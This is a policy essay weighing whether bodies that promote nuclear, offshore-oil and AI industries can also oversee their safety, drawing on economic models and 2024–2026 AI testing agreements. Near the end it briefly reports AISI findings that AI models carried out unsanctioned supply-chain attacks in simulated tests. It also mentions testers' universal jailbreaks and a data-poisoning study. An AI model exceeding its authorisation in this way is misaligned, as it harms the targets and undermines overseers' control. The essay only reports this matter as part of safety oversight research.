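A regulator gets blamed if a reactor melts down, but hardly anyone notices if a company gives up on a safe reactor because approval takes too long. Nuclear companies have argued for decades that this imbalance makes the NRC demand too much. In a 1994 study that utilities commissioned from the consulting firm Towers Perrin, 41% of the plant employees surveyed reported retribution by the NRC for not going along with its requests. The utilities had an interest in that finding, but the NRC's own inspector general concluded a year later that the agency's inspectors lacked a clear idea of how to focus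 on the issues that mattered most for safety.

In 1997, Congress's audit office made the opposite complaint, that the NRC tolerated declining performance at some plants. The two criticisms could both be true, since inspectors can be strict about paperwork and still miss a serious defect. That would be a failure of judgement, which a wider or narrower mandate would not obviously correct. Slow licensing is also not unique to safety-only agencies, since the wait for a construction permit nearly tripled while the AEC was still promoting reactors.

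Congress nevertheless acted on the industry's complaint in the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement to reflect the benefits of nuclear energy to society. In January 2025 the NRC adopted a mission of protecting the public by "enabling" the safe use of nuclear technology through efficient licensing and oversight. This resembles a British growth duty more than a return to the AEC, because the NRC does not subsidise reactors or look for customers, and the Department of Energy remains responsible for developing the technology.

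President Trump went further in May 2025 with Executive Order 14300, which requires the NRC to review all its rules and guidance and to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. By July 2026 the NRC had more than 25 new rulemakings under way as a result, according to Longstreth and colleagues. The order leaves the 1974 division of functions in place, but the administration that set the NRC's timetable was also backing several experimental reactors and wanted them running by 4 July 2026.

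It is too early to tell whether these changes have made the NRC less careful. Longstreth and colleagues, whose organisation exists to promote energy innovation, see signs of positive results from the recent reforms but recommend only narrow adjustments from here on. They worry that constant restructuring will slow the NRC down, and that nuclear power will lose political support if people stop trusting the NRC's independence. The AEC's history supports the second worry, since distrust of the regulator hurt the industry in the early 1970s.

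### Reuniting the offshore bureaus

In April 2026 the Interior Department announced that it would merge BOEM and BSEE, and on 10 July Secretary Doug Burgum signed the order creating the Marine Minerals Administration (Stevenson 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). One director again oversees leasing, inspection and enforcement. Revenue collection stays in a separate office under a different assistant secretary.

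The department justifies the merger by saying that the two bureaus had overlapping work and had duplicated their managers, computer systems and support staff. Jim Noe, an energy lawyer quoted in Holland & Knight's *Shrunken Offshore Energy Regulator Faces an Outsize Challenge* (2026), agreed that the motive was efficiency rather than pressure from the oil industry, and said that people had talked of reuniting the bureaus ever since the split. In his order, Burgum also attributes the Deepwater Horizon disaster mainly to failures by the companies, not to the way MMS was organised. He may be right about what caused the blowout, but that does not clear MMS, because a regulator's job is to catch such failures.

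The order describes the old conflict as one between regulating drilling and collecting revenue, which keeping revenue separate would solve. But the 2011 commission's criticism was about leasing and safety, the two functions that Burgum has recombined. The commission's lead investigator called the merger plan "exceedingly reckless", according to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (2026), an article republished by Rep. Jared Huffman's office. Walter Cruickshank, a former offshore regulator, thought safety could still remain a focus if the department designed the new agency properly.

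Funding may matter as much to oversight as how the regulators are organised. The administration proposed cutting the two bureaus' staff by a combined 20% while adding seabed mining to their work. Burgum told Congress that he wanted more inspectors and that the savings would come from centralising support staff. In July, senior Democrats asked Congress's audit office to investigate whether the merger would weaken oversight.

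Critics of the new agency can cite two events from its first months, though neither proves their case. On 3 August the department proposed, through the agency, easing safety requirements for exploratory drilling in the Arctic. This was the Trump administration's second attempt, according to Anchondo (2026), in *Interior moves to ease Obama-era Arctic drilling requirements*. The first came while leasing and safety were still in separate bureaus. Later in August the acting director, Matt Giacona, was preparing to leave for Halliburton, an oilfield services company, according to Patteson (2026), in *Trump's head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton*, though officials at single-purpose regulators also take industry jobs.

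By November the agency had also held its first sale of a seabed mining lease, at 20 cents an acre (The Maritime Executive, *Trump Administration Auctions Deep Sea Mining Areas at 20 Cents Per Acre*, 2026). Burgum's order gives the director until April 2027 to settle the internal lines of authority for safety and environmental enforcement, which will determine whether leasing officials can overrule rig inspectors.

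## Why might promotion weaken safety oversight inside one body?

Too much changed at once in aviation, nuclear power and offshore oil for anyone to isolate the effect of a combined mandate. Economists and legal scholars have instead asked how an honest, competent official would behave with two jobs to do. The case for separation drawn from their work depends on four claims: growth is easier to see than safety, officials put their effort where superiors can see results, the two jobs compete for that effort, and a separate safety body would avoid the problem. All four are open to objection, and the claim about a separate body needs the most qualification.

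### Growth is easier to see than safety

A ministry that promotes AI can report results every quarter, such as investment announced or data centres begun. But if its testers persuade a developer to fix a model that would have helped somebody make a biological weapon, nobody can prove that an attack would otherwise have happened. The minister can't tell whether a year without an attack was due to excellent testing or luck.

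But accidents are extremely visible when they do happen. An official who expects blame for a disaster but no credit for growth may be too cautious, as nuclear companies have long said the NRC is.

Which mistake is more likely depends partly on how soon harm follows a bad decision and how easily investigators can trace the harm to that decision. Investigators can usually work out why an airliner crashed. But a cyberattack that relied on an AI model might come years after testers had passed the model, when the officials responsible had moved to other posts, and nobody might know which model the attackers used. So the claim is probably stronger for AI than for aviation, at least until a serious accident that everyone can trace to a particular model. After that, officials could easily become too cautious.

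A minister can count some of what testers produce, such as the reports they publish and the models they examine. But these counts measure only activity, as did the high number of inspections the FAA made of ValuJet.

### Officials put their effort where superiors can see results

The standard model of this problem comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). In the model, an employer wants several things from a worker, cannot observe the worker's effort, and sets pay according to imperfect measures of it. Their running example is a plan to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Teachers would spend more time on the basic skills in the test and less on encouraging curiosity or teaching clear writing. The employer may do better to pay a flat salary, even if the tests measure basic skills well.

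In the version with two tasks, of which the employer can measure only the first, the best rate of reward for the measurable task is proportional to

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂).

B₁ and B₂ are how much the employer gains from a little more effort on the measurable task and the unmeasured task, respectively. C₁₂ is how much harder an extra hour on one task makes the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task gets harder as the worker does more of it. If the tasks compete for the worker's time, C₁₂ is positive and the employer should reward the measurable task less, perhaps not at all. The employer should reward it more if the tasks help each other, which makes C₁₂ negative.

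A simpler example shows how this might work in a body that both promotes and oversees AI. An official has 10 units of effort to divide between safety, s, and promotion, p. The public gains 8√s from the safety work and 6√p from the promotion, so each extra unit of effort in either job adds less than the one before. The public gains most in total when a little more effort would add the same benefit in either job, which means 4/√s = 3/√p. Since s + p = 10, this gives s = 6.4 and p = 3.6.

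Now suppose the official's superiors notice only half the value of safety. An official who wants their approval maximises 4√s + 6√p instead, and chooses s of about 3.1, even though the official has taken no bribe and has no special liking for AI companies. The table shows the results for other levels of attention.

| How superiors see safety | Effort on safety | Effort on promotion | Public's total gain |
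|---|---|---|---|
| At full value | 6.4 | 3.6 | 31.6 |
| At half its value | 3.1 | 6.9 | 29.8 |
| At a quarter of its value | 1.0 | 9.0 | 26.0 |
| At twice its value, as after a disaster | 8.8 | 1.2 | 30.3 |

When safety work is counted at half its value, the gain from it falls by about 31%, but the public's total gain falls by only 6% because extra promotion offsets most of the loss. That result depends heavily on the square roots. If testing catches nothing until it reaches a certain depth, halving safety effort could eliminate nearly all of its value.

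Political pressure can push an agency towards promotion even though civil servants don't earn commission and most already have the flat salary that Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend for jobs like theirs. Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, applies the model to American agencies and accepts that governments reward and punish much less precisely than companies do. But Congress can cut an agency's budget or summon its head to an unpleasant hearing, and a president can dismiss political appointees. These sanctions fall mostly on the people at the top. Technical staff may care more about finding a dangerous flaw than about pleasing a minister, so the pull towards promotion is probably weakest among them. The ValuJet memo fits this pattern, since FAA staff recommended considering recertification and their superiors did not act on it.

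Biber's main case is the US Forest Service. A 1960 law required it to manage its land for recreation, wildlife and several other uses as well as for timber. The service had long concentrated on timber and took years to develop good information about the other goals. Biber argues that an agency will neglect a goal that is hard to measure and interferes with one that is easier to measure, even if no industry has captured the agency and its staff want what Congress wants. Biber's article, published 13 years after the FAA's dual mandate supposedly ended, still lists the FAA among agencies with conflicting goals.

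The Forest Service also had a financial reason to favour timber, because part of its budget came from timber sales. Members of Congress from timber-producing states pressed it to cut more. Biber recognises that if Congress quietly wanted more logging, the service was doing what its superiors wanted, and the fault lay with them. A government would likewise be at fault if it announced strict AI oversight but judged its officials on investment.

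### The two jobs compete for the same effort

In the worked example, every hour spent on promotion is an hour lost to safety. That is sometimes true, as when a senior official must choose between a trade mission and a meeting about a troubling test result. But some work can serve both purposes. For example, measuring how reliably a model writes software helps show how useful it would be to both businesses and hackers.

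As Carrigan argued about the offshore agency, two functions may have conflicting goals and still need the same information. Another of his examples is the Federal Reserve, which both sets American monetary policy and supervises banks. At a congressional hearing in 2010, its chairman, Ben Bernanke, and a former chairman, Paul Volcker, defended the combination, saying that supervision gave the Fed knowledge it needed as a central bank. Critics replied that the Fed might be tempted to set monetary policy to protect struggling banks and hide its own failures as their supervisor. Both could be right, since both effects come from combining the two roles. Congress left supervision with the Fed and added a vice chairman responsible for it.

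For AI, promotion and safety oversight seem to overlap most in basic measurement and least in decisions about whether to delay or restrict a product, so the case for separating them is stronger for those decisions. Some people argue that promotion can even help safety, because a promotional role helps an overseer get access to companies' models.

The budget may also not be fixed at 10 units, because ministers may give more to a body that promises growth. But the increase would have to be very large to solve the problem. If superiors see only half the value of safety work, the official spends 4/13 of any budget on it, so the body would need about 21 units to give safety the 6.4 it should have had from the original 10.

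### A separate safety body would escape the problem

Holmstrom and Milgrom also conclude that an employer should give the tasks that are easiest to measure to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another. Applied to government, this means a promotion agency with growth targets and a safety agency without any. If the safety agency has 6.4 units of effort and the promotion agency has 3.6, neither can move effort to the other's job.

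However, the benefit depends on who divides the budget. If it is the same superiors who notice only half of safety's value, they will give the safety agency about 3.1 units and the promotion agency 6.9, as the single official did, and separating the agencies will do nothing for safety. Separation helps only if somebody else sets the safety budget, or if a law or a long-term settlement protects it. The same question applies to CAISSI's budget, which passes through a department that also funds industry.

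Separation might still help if both bodies answer to the same superiors, because a separate budget makes neglect easier to see. Outsiders are unlikely to find out when an official in a combined body moves three people from testing to investment, but a minister who halves a safety agency's budget has to publish the figure, and the agency's head can object. *Structuring Regulators* (Carrigan and Poole, 2015) treats a regulator's independence from politicians as a separate design choice. Reformers can easily overlook that choice if they think only about which jobs belong together.

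In the model, a simpler remedy than reorganisation is to give officials less credit for promotion. If superiors count promotion at half its value too, the official maximises 4√s + 3√p and goes back to 6.4 for safety and 3.6 for promotion. In practice, the head of an AI testing body would not be judged on investment or on companies' launch dates. But officials might work less hard overall if they got less credit for both tasks, and ministers who want to announce new data centres may find it hard to stop rewarding the people who deliver them.

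A separate body with weak powers could even do harm. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a company that develops a general-purpose AI system and specialists that adapt it for particular uses. If a regulator sets a low safety standard only for the specialists, the developer can invest less in safety, knowing that the specialists must make up the difference. The finished product may then be less safe than with no rule. In one of their numerical examples, this happened in two of three areas of use. Adding a standard for the developer prevented it.

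The model is about companies, so it is only an analogy for government agencies. But a promotion agency could behave like the original developer and stop worrying about risk because another agency now has that job. If the other agency has few staff and no power to compel anyone, the government as a whole may become less careful.

### Opposed bodies find more evidence

Another argument for separation concerns information. Suppose a minister is deciding whether to loosen an AI safety rule, tighten it or leave it alone, and an official gets credit only if the rule changes. Evidence of risk favours tightening, and evidence of needless cost favours loosening. If the official finds both, the two cancel out, the rule stays as it is, and the official gets no credit for the work.

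*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) starts from this problem. If a search on either side turns up good evidence 40% of the time, an official who searches one side has a 40% chance of changing the rule. Searching both sides raises the chance only to 48%, because the rule changes only if exactly one search succeeds. A busy official may not bother with a second search that adds only eight percentage points.

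Two officials, one arguing for each side, have a stronger incentive to search. Searching raises each official's chance of winning from zero to 24% (0.4 × 0.6) if the opponent searches too. The reward for searching is three times the single official's reward for the second search. Courts work roughly this way, with a lawyer on each side and a judge who need not investigate.

The argument is weaker if officials can earn credit for thorough research whatever its conclusion, because a minister who could reward such research directly would have less need for advocates. Advocates also have a reason to hide evidence that hurts their side. A promotion agency might keep quiet about a dangerous fault in a product, and a safety agency might not mention that a feared ability turned out to be trivial. The system works best when each side can check the other's evidence, which is hard in AI because a few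 companies hold much of it.

### Two overseers are harder to capture

The models so far assume that officials are honest, but *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) assumes that they are not. A regulator that knows everything about a company can offer to conceal all of it in return for favours. The paper shows that dividing regulatory duties and the means of monitoring the company among several self-interested regulators can leave each of them less room for such deals.

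This result comes from a model that divides oversight among several overseers. People sometimes use it to argue for taking promotion away from regulators, but creating a separate agency to promote AI would not add an overseer, because that agency would not inspect anything. The result applies more closely to having one body test AI systems for cyber risks and another test them for biological risks, or having two bodies test the same system independently.

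Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet (2010), in *The Public Management of Risk*, study an arrangement in which one monitor checks a company's precautions before any accident and a different one investigates afterwards. They find that this separation makes an investigation more likely and helps prevent capture. American aviation already works this way, with the FAA certifying aircraft and the National Transportation Safety Board investigating crashes. An AI institute that tested a model before release would be an awkward choice to investigate an accident involving that model, because the institute might have to report its own mistake. This is a good reason to create an independent investigator, whichever ministry promotes the industry.

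### Carrigan's comparison of 144 agencies

In his dissertation, Carrigan used the White House budget office's ratings of nearly every federal programme between 2002 and 2008, on a scale from 0 to 100. He combined the results part of each programme's rating into scores for 144 agencies.

| Type of agency | Number | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No regulatory programmes | 95 | 56.2 |
| Only regulatory programmes | 11 | 63.3 |
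| Both regulatory and other programmes | 38 | 47.9 |

The 38 combined agencies scored on average about nine points lower than the others, a gap that would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. After Carrigan controlled for each agency's funding and department, the gap was about 9.5 points, or roughly 20% of the average combined agency's score.

This supports the general suspicion of combined mandates, but it does not fit the multitask model very well. The combined agencies did about equally poorly on their regulatory programmes, which scored 49.0, and their other programmes, which scored 48.2. If effort had drifted away from regulation, the other programmes should have done well. Confusion about the agency's purpose might explain why both did poorly. In staff surveys, 29% of employees at combined agencies strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared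 with about 32% at other agencies. That difference accounted for only part of the gap in scores between combined and other agencies.

The equal scores may be weaker evidence against the model than they seem, because budget officials graded programmes on written goals that could be assessed. The model predicts neglect of the work that nobody can assess, and the ratings would hardly show it.

There are other reasons to be cautious about Carrigan's findings. The "other programmes" included grants, loans and research, so most of these agencies were not promoting the industries they regulated. Agencies with more conservative reputations got higher scores from George W. Bush's budget office, though Carrigan adjusted for this in some of his tests. He also could not observe the same agency before and after a split. Governments may give several jobs to one agency because those jobs are difficult and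 closely connected, in which case separate agencies might have done them just as badly.

Carrigan also checked whether mixing other kinds of work was equally harmful. For five of the six kinds he examined, it made no significant difference, which suggests that regulation is unusually hard to combine with other work. But Carrigan (2018), in *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, found that agencies with more programmes did worse in general. An AI institute that tests models, writes standards, advises ministers and defends exporters might struggle partly because it has too much to do. Moving almost any of its work elsewhere, including promotion, would help with that.

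### What a split costs

Splitting promotion and safety oversight between two agencies duplicates work, because both have to understand the same technology. As a rough guide, the worked example suggests that if superiors notice only half of safety's value, a properly funded split is worthwhile only if duplication uses less than about 11% of total effort. If they notice only a quarter, the split is worthwhile even if duplication uses almost a third. Duplication could be a serious drawback for AI, because few people can evaluate frontier models well and the two agencies would compete with AI companies, and with each other, to hire them.

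Agencies with related powers also have to coordinate. Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, treat this as an inevitable challenge whenever Congress gives several agencies authority in the same field. Two agencies may fight over a popular subject and both avoid an unpopular one. One agency could give an AI company a grant to build something that the other is about to restrict. Biber thinks it would be silly to have separate agencies for logging, mining, grazing and recreation on the same land, since they would need yet another agency to settle their disputes, and it would face the same conflicts between goals. For AI, the head of government's office would probably have to settle disputes, and that office is busy and very interested in growth.

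A split also creates the opposite problem, because it leaves the safety agency with little reason to care about growth and other benefits. For example, a medical AI system might save 500 lives a year but cause 20 deaths. An agency that answers only for the deaths the system causes may block it, and the 500 people who die each year without it will never know that it could have helped them.

How serious a problem the safety agency's narrow view is depends on the agency's powers. If it advises a minister who also hears from a promotion agency, its narrow view is useful, for the reason Dewatripont and Tirole give. If it can block a product itself, it has to act as judge as well as advocate, and the law should specify how much weight it must give to benefits, which would not require it to seek investors.

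## What does a promotional role give an AI overseer?

The main argument for letting an AI tester also promote the industry is that promotion helps it get access to new models. An overseer needs to see models before their release, and if it has no legal power, it sees them only when companies choose to cooperate. Companies cooperate more willingly with a body that also helps them. On this view, a tester that lost its promotional role would have less to test. Britain's AI minister gave Parliament part of this argument in March 2026, writing that AISI's close collaboration with developers lets the two sides share information that reduces risks (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

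Early access does matter. The evidence that promotion secures it is thin.

### Does an overseer need to see models before release?

A company that runs a model on its own servers can correct it after launch, although people may misuse it in the meantime. If the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, people can keep copies that nobody can recall, so the company has to fix any dangerous flaw before release.

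Testing after release still has some value, and a government can test downloadable models without anyone's cooperation. In 2026 AISI found that two downloadable models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. This gap gives a government a rough idea of how long it has before an ability it first saw in a closed model is available to everyone.

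But cooperation gives testers access that no customer gets. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently provide models with weakened safeguards or none, which lets testers measure what a criminal could do after getting past the safeguards. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

Even testing before release may come too late, because a company can use a powerful model in its own research before selling it. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a set of proposals for federal law, recommends periodic outside assessments partly for this reason. A government that wants to examine models during this internal use is asking companies for much more access than a look at them just before release.

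### What the voluntary agreements have delivered

OpenAI and Anthropic made the first US testing agreements in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. By the end of that year, the American and British institutes had jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. In September 2025, the US centre announced that both companies had made security improvements because of its work with the British institute (NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025)).

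The centre, by then called CAISI, renegotiated both agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased.

By February 2024, AISI had begun testing models before their release. It had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025, according to *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025). Working with OpenAI and Anthropic, its staff attacked the companies' protections against biological misuse and found dozens of weaknesses, including new universal jailbreaks, which are general methods of getting past a model's safeguards.

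AISI has found weaknesses in every system it has tested. But for some kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past one model's safeguards as to get past those of a model released six months earlier. AISI's findings may have contributed to this improvement, although the companies also have their own testers and reasons to improve, and there is no similar model developed without AISI's help for comparison.

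There is little public information about how deep the testing went. When NIST announced the 2026 agreements, it didn't say how long before release its testers receive a model, how long they have to test it, or how many flaws the companies fix after testers find them. Beaumont's review doesn't give these figures for AISI either. The number of evaluations alone is therefore a poor guide to the value of the testing, since forty quick checks of finished products would be worth much less than ten long studies done with the developers' help.

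### When access was late, partial or refused

Access has been uneven even within one government. When Anthropic gave selected partners its Mythos model in April 2026, AISI was able to test the model's cyber abilities. But the American agency that defends critical infrastructure against cyberattacks still didn't have access weeks later, according to IFP, a US think tank.

On 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to Britain's AISI, the first time it had excluded the institute from pre-release testing (Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* reported that some in Britain feared the US government would become the only one to review frontier models (Ruberry (2026)). On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6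 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, news broke that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until US officials had tested them (Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which wanted to make sure American systems were secure before allies saw the models. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that an official justified the request to Politico by saying "they're American companies". The White House withdrew it by 11 October (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). That is the 17-day gap usually cited, but for Anthropic's models the trouble had begun about three weeks earlier, with Mythos 5.1.

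This weakens the argument from goodwill, which depends on companies deciding who sees their models. In 2026 the US government increasingly made that decision for them. However helpful AISI had been to OpenAI and Anthropic, the White House could still have made its request.

Narayan, the AI minister, whose responsibilities also include growth, lobbied for Britain to regain access and credited a recent summit of ministers and technology executives with the result (Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). A defender of combined mandates might cite this as support, and good relations with the industry may well have helped. But they were the minister's relations, and AISI could benefit from them without doing any promotion itself. Narayan was also cautious about how long the arrangement would last, saying that a country reliant on others' technology had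 to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### Does promoting the industry earn goodwill?

The main agreements don't suggest that promotion persuaded companies to cooperate. If it had, the agreements should show companies noticeably keener to work with the American centre after it took on a role serving industry, and less keen to work with AISI.

| Date | Testing body | Companies | Body's role at the time |
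|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | US AI Safety Institute | OpenAI, Anthropic | AI safety |
| December 2025 | AISI | Google DeepMind, extending earlier work | Research on risks |
| May 2026 | CAISI, the renamed US institute | Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | Testing, and industry's main contact in government |
| May 2026 | AISI | Microsoft | Research on risks |

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to testing while the American body, CAISI, still had "safety" in its name. Britain's AISI announced its partnership with Microsoft on 5 May 2026, the same day CAISI announced its own. CAISI's new promotional role may have helped bring in some of the later companies, but AISI was evidently an acceptable partner without one.

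The argument that promotion helps an overseer gain access is stronger when testing is part of a wider deal. Beaumont writes that AISI's collaborations with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere deepened as part of broader agreements between those companies and the British government. A company may have accepted testing as part of a package that also contained things it wanted. If so, promotion helped AISI gain access, but AISI didn't have to do the promoting. Ministers can offer such a package even if separate organisations handle testing and investment, as long as the two coordinate.

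Companies also have reasons to cooperate besides gratitude. Cooperation gives them skilled attackers who look for flaws in their products, and the benefit of classified intelligence and weapons expertise, which OpenAI's blueprint lists among the things that no private company can replicate. A body can offer this kind of help with safety without having any duty to make the industry grow. The US centre's job of arranging tests for companies is similar, but it also has the job of opposing foreign regulation, and it is hard to see why testers would need that to get a model from Microsoft.

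Another motive is political. OpenAI's *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation* cited the company's commitment to work with the US centre while urging California not to duplicate federal safety efforts. Voluntary testing can therefore help a company argue against compulsory rules. A government might still think the access worth having, but it should count this as a drawback.

AISI has published bad results about the two companies it has worked with most, although testers who depend on goodwill might be expected to keep such results quiet. On 28 September 2026, while the White House's request was still in force, it published a finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. (A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software or services that the target relies on.) In October it published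 an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued such an attack during one of AISI's own tests. Outsiders can't know what AISI left out.

### Hiring people from the companies

Many of the people who can evaluate frontier models well work for the companies that make them. A body on friendly terms with the industry may find it easier to hire these experts, borrow them or ask them questions, while a more distant safety regulator might fall behind on the technology.

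AISI's growth is some evidence on this. AISI reports that it took on 23 researchers between October 2023 and February 2024, had more than 30 by May 2024, and later had over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Several of its first leaders came from industry. Jade Leung had led OpenAI's governance team, and AISI's chief scientist and research director had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AISI attracted top technical staff despite paying less than the private sector.

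AISI recruited as a research body concerned with risk, so an overseer does not need a promotional role to attract staff. Such a role might even deter people who would take a pay cut to study dangerous models but not to help their former employer find customers. AISI could also offer researchers priority use of a public computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion, which may make up for some of the lost salary.

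In America, a lack of money seems to have been the bigger obstacle. The science policy organisation FAS's proposal, *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, called the centre's funding precarious and said it lacked the resources and powers to evaluate the most advanced threats independently. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a congressional hearing in January 2026 that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026).

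OpenAI wants Congress to let the centre hire quickly at competitive pay, on the model of the government's semiconductor programme. It also proposes temporary "tours of duty" in government for AI researchers, which would bring in up-to-date knowledge. But a researcher who expects to return to OpenAI next year has a reason to judge its models leniently, and would also learn a good deal about its competitors' models. The American and British institutes agreed in April 2024 to exchange experts, which spreads knowledge without creating this conflict of interest.

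An institute could protect itself by barring recruits from working on models made by their past or likely future employers. The US centre has agreements with five companies, so a recruit barred from one company's models could still work on the others'. The rule would restrict the institute's work more if most recruits came from the same company. A testing body with no promotional duties would need the same rule, because the danger comes from staff moving between the body and the companies.

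### Does safety help AI to spread?

If making AI safer also makes it more popular, a body responsible for both safety and promotion has few trade-offs to make. Lehane (2026), writing as OpenAI's head of global affairs in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, describes strong safeguards as "part of the infrastructure required for widespread adoption". The British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* similarly presented AISI's work with companies as a way to unlock AI's potential while keeping people safe. The aviation industry had hoped that federal licensing in 1926 would have the same effect.

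This is largely true of faults that customers notice. A bank won't buy a model that leaks its clients' data, so a developer that fixes the leak will sell more. But the bank has much less reason to care whether the same model would help a stranger make a pathogen, because the bank is no more likely than anyone else to be the victim and the model writes its software equally well either way. Customers will therefore pay for reliability, but probably not much for protection against rare catastrophes that would mostly hurt other people.

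The two aims also conflict over timing. In June 2026 the US government imposed temporary export restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively banned foreigners from using them. It also asked OpenAI to limit access to GPT-5.6, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report. These measures may well have made attacks less likely, but they also kept products from willing customers, so an official responsible for exports would have had good reason to oppose the measures.

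Lehane accepts that such conflicts can happen, since he thinks safety should come first if developers cannot meet certain safety standards without slowing the growth of AI's capabilities. Carvão calls the choice between innovation and regulation a false one, but he also warns that competition can lead developers to rush out products without the safety features they need. Safety could easily help the industry over ten years and still cost a company money in the week before a launch, which is when a testing body has to decide whether to object.

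### Why has OpenAI asked for more funding for its tester?

OpenAI has supported the US centre for some time. *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025), a memo from the advocacy group ARI, lists OpenAI among more than 90 organisations that backed NIST's budget request for 2025. In its June 2026 blueprint, OpenAI goes much further, asking Congress to make the centre permanent, fund it properly and have its director report directly to a cabinet member. Once the centre has enough capacity, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before public release.

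The American Civil Liberties Union also backed the 2025 funding request, although suspicion is natural when a company wants more money for its examiner. An examiner without enough money to run tests helps only companies with something to hide. The conditions in the blueprint are more revealing than the request. The centre could recommend changes to a model but not block it. If it missed its legal deadline for lack of staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. Congress would also override state laws on the same risks.

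The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI a Markup* points out that the evaluation requirement would bind only in proportion to the centre's capacity to evaluate models. If Congress adopted the requirement but understaffed the centre, OpenAI could often release its models anyway. So OpenAI's request for the centre to be funded goes against its own narrowest interest.

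Given the letter to Newsom, OpenAI may be willing to accept a federal evaluator without the power to say no partly to get rid of state regulators. However, the blueprint would also turn the main requirements of three state laws into enforceable federal ones. In September 2026 OpenAI endorsed four more California bills, some of which it had previously not supported. I can only guess at its motives, and the effect on the centre matters more.

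That effect could be bad even if OpenAI is sincere. A centre that relied on AI companies to lobby Congress for its budget would need them for money as well as models. Its director might then hesitate to publish a harsh report on an OpenAI product shortly before a vote on funding. The US Forest Service had a similar problem when part of its budget came from timber sales. Setting the budget for several years at a time would reduce the pressure, as would support from groups that don't make AI.

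### Would a legal right of access work better?

A law giving an overseer the right to examine models could make companies' goodwill much less important. Some MPs have proposed giving AISI this right, and the EU's AI Office already has it for general-purpose models. OpenAI's request for compulsory evaluations in its blueprint also weakens the argument from goodwill, because the company evidently doesn't need a promoter to persuade it to accept them.

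Companies compelled to cooperate might share only what the law demands, whereas willing companies have shared a lot. Some have let AISI attack the systems they use internally to monitor their own models. Anthropic worked with AISI on a large study of data poisoning, in which an attacker plants corrupted examples in a model's training data. A statute could require companies to hand over a model without its safeguards, but it could not easily require an engineer to mention an odd result that the testers hadn't thought to ask about. Boeing's technical pilots misled the FAA about the 737 MAX even though the agency had the power to refuse to certify the plane.

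Suppose developers voluntarily submit four out of five frontier models for testing, and with their help testers find 60% of the serious flaws in those four. If flaws are equally common in all five models, the testers find 48% of the total. A law that brought in the fifth model would be an improvement as long as testers still found more than 48% when developers cooperated grudgingly. But companies may be more inclined to withhold a model they have doubts about. If the fifth model has twice as many flaws as each of the others, voluntary testing finds only 40% of the total, and the law would be an improvement even with a larger loss of cooperation.

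Nobody knows how large the loss would be. It need not be very large, because a law can set a minimum for what companies must share and leave them free to share more. They would still want expert help in finding flaws. They might fear that a regulator would use information they volunteered to punish them, so it would help to protect it or to separate the testers from the officials who impose fines.

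A British legal right of access would not have settled the dispute of September 2026, because Parliament has no authority over the White House. If American officials told a company to withhold a model and British law required the company to hand it over, the company might delay its launch in Britain. That would keep an untested model off the British market, but British businesses that wanted to use it would have to wait. A minister with growth targets would then be under pressure to grant an exemption.

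## How has the US AI testing centre in the Commerce Department balanced the two aims?

The US AI testing centre began with "safety" in its name and took on promotional duties in June 2025, but its staff kept testing models for dangerous abilities. It changed more in 2026, when it lost two directors, officials told it to stop publishing its reviews of models, and White House staff took a growing part in running it. Promotion explains only part of these later changes, though critics of the FAA's dual mandate might have predicted something like them.

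### From safety institute to innovation centre

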